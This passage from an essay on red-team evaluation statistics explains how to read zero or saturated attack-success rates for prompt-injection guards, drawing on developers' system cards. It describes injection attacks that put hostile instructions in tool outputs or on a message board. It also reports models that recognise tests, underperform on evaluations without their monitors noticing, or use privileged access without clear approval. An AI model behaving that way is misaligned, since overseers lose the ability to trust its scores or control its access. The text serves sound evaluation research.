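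Some defences have no guard to remove, because the developer trained the resistance into the target model. Step 3 then has to use the trained model, because the training may have made it idle. For step 4, the nearest substitute for a null guard is to run the same attacks on an older or more compliant model. If that model fails to resist them, the attacks can work and the judge can record it. The delivery log still has to come from the new model, because it may open different files from the older one.

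The three-stage guard's zeros on ACEA's Target 4 pass the first four steps because the same attacker succeeded there 19 and 21 times against the minimal guard. But Shen and colleagues planted no weakness and report no runs with harmless messages, and a guard that blocked every message would have produced the same zeros. By the table's standard, these zeros are good candidates for saturation but not confirmed cases.

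### How many attacks a zero needs

A zero from a handful of attacks is weak evidence even when every control passes. If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% one-sided upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 attacks the bound is 9.5%, so a defence that lets through one attack in eleven on average could still block all 30. For a larger number of attacks n, the bound is roughly 3 / n.

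| Attacks, none successful | 95% upper bound | Chance of this zero if the true rate is 1% | If it is 4.4% | If it is 13.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 90% | 63% | 24% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% | 26% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 1.1% | under 0.01% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%. That is low, but an attacker can put the same injection in front of thousands of agents, and at that rate it could succeed against 23 in every thousand.

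The same formula gives the chance that a useless guard scored zero by luck. Here p is the ASR with the null guard, or with the minimal guard if there is no null-guard result. On Target 4, where the weakest defence had an ASR of 70%, the chance of no successes in 30 rounds is about 2 in 10¹⁶. On Target 1, the two versions of the minimal guard had ASRs of 13.3% and 4.4%, so a useless guard would score 0 out of 30 with a probability of 1.4% or about 26%, respectively.

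To keep the chance of seeing zero successes by luck below 5%, a tester needs 3 attacks if the baseline success rate is 70%, 21 if it is 13.3%, 66 if it is 4.4% and 299 if it is 1%. A permissive target therefore requires far fewer attacks.

The 4.4% baseline is an estimate from 4 successes in 90 rounds, which is consistent with a true rate only slightly above 1%. Comparing the two guards directly is safer. The three-stage guard allowed no successes in its own 90 rounds. If the two guards were equally good, all four successes would occur against the minimal guard about 6% of the time.

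### When rounds depend on each other

These calculations assume that one attack's result doesn't affect the next, but ACEA's repeated runs suggest otherwise. The three runs behind the 13.3% had 6, 0 and 6 successes in 30 rounds each. If the rounds were independent, the chance of at least one of the three runs having no successes would be only 4%, and the expected variance in successes between runs would be about 3.5 instead of the observed 12.

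Three runs are too few to establish the cause, but a plausible one is that the attacker learns within a run, so one early success can lead to several more.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes the standard correction for related trials. If prompts come in groups of m similar ones, and results within a group have correlation ρ, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

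With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, a benchmark of 520 prompts carries about as much information as 274 independent ones. Dividing ACEA's 30 rounds by the ratio of the two variances leaves about 9, and the upper bound for a clean run rises from 9.5% to roughly 29%, though this figure is crude. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the formula for independent trials is only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation.

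Repeating whole runs, with the attacker's memory wiped each time, makes the run the unit of analysis and avoids having to estimate the correlation between rounds. On Target 1, each version of the three-stage guard had three runs with no successes. If the 90 rounds in those runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per round would be 3.3%. With runs as the unit, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs containing a success is 63%. Ten runs with no successes would lower that bound to 26%.

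Kaur applies the same rule to human attackers, so an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one based on the previous reply, has run one trial. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these statistics in their own favour by counting each prompt as a separate trial.

The successes and the trials also need to be counted in the same unit. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%, but users receive individual responses, and the published numbers aren't enough to calculate the rate per response.

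### How far a clean result should change the odds

An upper bound limits the true rate, but it doesn't show how strongly a clean result favours the conclusion that a system is safe. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the system is unsafe and that its risk is acceptable. Let q₁ be the probability that one trial produces a recorded success if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the probability if it is safe. For n independent trials without a success,

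likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. In Kaur's invented example, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, or 1/9. Someone who began at even odds should now put the chance that the system is unsafe at 10%.

If the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones, the ratio is 1, and failed campaigns are no evidence that a system is safe, however many there are. If the rates are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns give a ratio of about 1/7.6, which is weaker evidence than the single failure in the first example. A good test therefore needs an attack with a high ASR on unsafe systems and a low ASR on safe ones.

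The formula shows why a zero is uninformative when a control fails. If the judge cannot detect a success, the attack never arrives, or the agent does nothing, no trial can record a success, whether or not the guard works. Then q₁ and q₀ are both zero, the ratio is 1, and no number of clean trials changes the odds. A floor effect makes a zero uninformative for the same reason.

Estimating q₁ requires a positive control, which in a test of a guard is the null-guard run. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build reference models that would work as positive controls in tests of dangerous capabilities, but almost never publish the success rate against them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a system known to be acceptable.

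Suppose a good guard would let through 1% of attacks. On Target 4, where the baseline attack success rate is 70%, 30 independent rounds with no successful attacks almost rule out a useless guard. On Target 1, where the baseline is 4.4%, a useless guard is 0.35 times as likely as a good one to produce that result, so the chance that the guard is useless falls only from 50% to 26%.

For benchmarks with a fixed list of prompts, Kaur assumes that a safe system causes harm half as often as an unsafe one, and calculates how many prompts with no harmful replies would shift the odds toward the system being safe.

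| Harm rate of the unsafe system | Prompts needed to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The hundredfold column would suit a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one. The numbers depend on assuming a halved rate; if the safe system never caused harm, about half as many prompts would be enough.

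AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for a clean result to cut the odds tenfold for harms that occur in 1% of prompts. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, enough to halve the odds at a harm rate of 0.1% but far too few at 0.01%. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, no clean result can halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for harms this rare and rely on other kinds of evidence.

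A more sensitive judge can move the limit without adding prompts, because it raises the recorded harm rate. So can an attack that separates safe from unsafe systems more sharply, because each trial then provides more evidence.

For rare harms, a single success also provides more evidence than a clean result. With 520 prompts, the two provide equal evidence when the unsafe system's harm rate is about 0.13%. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one success. At 0.01%, one success provides about 26 times as much as a clean result.

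### When every attack succeeds

An ASR stuck at 100% needs the opposite controls. The judge may record a success for any reply, the harness may ignore the guard's decisions, or the attacker's goal may be something the agent does anyway. The ASR should fall to zero when the target gives a fixed harmless reply, when a stub guard blocks everything, and when the experimenter removes the attack. If it does in all three runs, the original successes are probably real.

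When every attempt succeeds, the test is saturated at the top of the scale and cannot rank the attacks or show small differences between guards. Thirty successes in thirty attempts give a lower bound of 90.5% on the true success rate. A guard that stops one attack in twenty would show no effect in 21% of runs of thirty attempts.

Sometimes the number of attempts causes the saturation. Many tests count a scenario as broken if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of breaking the scenario. A guard that halves the chance per attempt to 2.5% lowers the chance of a break only to 92%. Reporting the success rate per attempt makes the guard's effect visible.

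Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a report on the model's abilities and safety) describes a test with scores near the top of the scale. It measured whether a version of the model with reduced safety training could run a political influence campaign on simulated social media. The model scored 28.5 and 29.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios. Anthropic called the test saturated because it no longer separated levels of ability near the threshold that matters for Anthropic's safety policy. The simulated users also may not react as people would. Anthropic recorded the result as inconclusive and is developing a new test.

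### Injection tests that developers have retired

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retired two prompt-injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had saturated them. Both put hostile instructions in tool outputs, and the second used stronger attacks. Two months earlier, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) listed the following scores, where 1 is the best possible.

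| Model | Connectors | Search and Function-Calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |

The older models serve as a positive control. GPT-5.1 Thinking's low scores show that the attacks could succeed and that the judge could detect success, so the perfect scores on Connectors are unlikely to come from a broken test. OpenAI tested recent versions of the older models, so their scores are a more reliable control than figures copied from earlier reports. The sections on prompt injection don't report delivery or clean-run utility for the two tests.

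"Saturated" describes Connectors well, but it is less accurate for Search and Function-Calling, because the best model there was still 5.4 points short of a perfect score and the three newest models differed by almost five points. Later models may have closed that gap, but the sentence announcing the change includes no newer scores.

The replacements are tests built with GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of its direct ones. OpenAI calls the direct test saturated, but it also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the attacker. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI controlled for this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data.

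OpenAI also reports a benchmark run by Gray Swan, built from attacks that people submitted in its competitions. Within 15 attempts, these attacks succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the benchmark still shows a difference between the two models.

A smaller test of GPT-6 Astra comes closer to the full procedure. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task without an internet connection. They had access only to a simulated message board containing instructions to do things such as disclose private information. Both models tested found the board in at least 97.5% of runs, which confirms that the instructions reached them. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, so the attack could work and the scoring could detect it. GPT-6 Astra never followed them, although it interacted with the board in 27% of runs.

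Anthropic reports an attack success rate (ASR) for Claude Fable 5.1 of 1.0% overall and 0.0% for tasks with tools, after 15 attempts on a similar version of Gray Swan's benchmark. Most models from other developers had rates between 24% and 53%, so the attacks and the judge were working. Anthropic left out models that competitors had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than the rest.

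A safety filter passed 23% of the runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a low ASR could have partly reflected that model's behavior rather than Claude Fable 5.1's. Anthropic counted the two groups separately and found about the same success rate in each, with one success in 1,653 runs for Claude Opus 4.8 and four in 5,471 for Claude Fable 5.1.

Anthropic also warns that a fixed list of attacks can give a false sense of security, and its next test supports this. Gray Swan trained an attack program on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against Claude Fable 5.1. It succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios, whereas the ASR for coding on the fixed list had been 0.3%. Real attackers seldom get to practise on the exact task or try 200 times, so the higher figure doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed in use. It does show that the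 ASR was low partly because the list of attacks was fixed.

This test includes runs without Anthropic's injection probes, which check tool results for hidden instructions. These runs are equivalent to a null-guard run. On Claude Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded without the probes and 2.05% with them, so the probes stopped about 78% of the attacks that would have worked. On Claude Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning, 0.15% of attempts succeeded without the probes and 0.20% with them. The Sonnet 5 result is a floor effect, not evidence against the probes, because almost no attacks succeeded even without them.

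Gray Swan found an error in its earlier results that none of the six controls is designed to catch. Runs labelled "without thinking" had used extended reasoning, because the default setting had changed for newer models. Logging the settings each run actually used would protect against this error and against a "null guard" that is still switched on.

### What the controls cannot show

Passing a negative control doesn't make a test's positive results correct. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows this with a method for interpreting features, which are patterns in a language model's internal activity. The method labels a feature with a word if the feature is active far more often than usual when that word comes next. It rejected all 16 meaningless features that the experimenters made up. They then removed 405 accepted features from the model's activity, one at a time.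 Removal had the specific effect on word prediction that the label implied for only 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of similar features with other labels.

Similarly, a judge may correctly record no successes among the empty or harmless replies in the control runs, yet be wrong about many of the successes it records on real attacks.

The choice of controls matters too. In another of the paper's experiments, a test rejected all of the first three kinds of meaningless input. The experimenters decided that these were too easy and replaced them, and the test then accepted 12 of 20. A benchmark team that designs its own controls can also make them too easy, and may not make a second attempt.

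The paper also shows what to do when a positive control fails. The experimenters were checking a program that tracks how a model's reasoning moves between ideas. As a positive control, they joined two solutions to the same problem, so the reasoning restarted in the middle. The program's measurements should have separated these from ordinary solutions, but the AUC was 0.39, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. Scrambled solutions gave 0.52 to 0.59, which could have been mistaken for proof that the program can't tell coherent reasoning from nonsense. Because the positive control had failed, the experimenters declared the whole check inconclusive. They had run the program on a smaller model than its developers used, and that model gave nearly the same answer to everything.

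A target model that recognises a test is a harder problem, because it may resist attacks during the test that it would follow in real use. All six controls run inside the test, so none can reveal this. If the target resists every attack that looks like part of a test, the null-guard run will also score zero, and the tester will conclude there is a floor effect. Kaur points out that this also distorts the likelihood ratio. A reference model that doesn't recognise the test gives too high a value for q₁, which makes a clean result look stronger than it is.

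Reading the model's reasoning helps only if the model writes its suspicions down. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model was less likely than three other recent Claude models to mention being tested. But an analysis of its internal activity found cases where it considered, without saying so, how a grader would see its actions. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform on evaluations without its monitors noticing.

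A more direct approach is to measure how realistic the test is. To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in use, OpenAI replayed real coding tasks with simulated tools, then asked a model to pick the original from each pair of original and replay. The model chose the replay 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Evaluators could run the same comparison between attack scenarios and records of ordinary work.

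Replays can also find problems that narrower tests miss. In one test of whether models try to get around a blocked action, GPT-6 Astra never tried. But in replays of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, it sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

Even a target that can't recognise the test may face different attacks in deployment. Kaur shows that a clean result puts no limit on the harm rate there unless the evaluator assumes some connection between the test prompts and real prompts. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user messages and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the messages. But most of those users weren't attackers, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Measuring that would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows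 of none.
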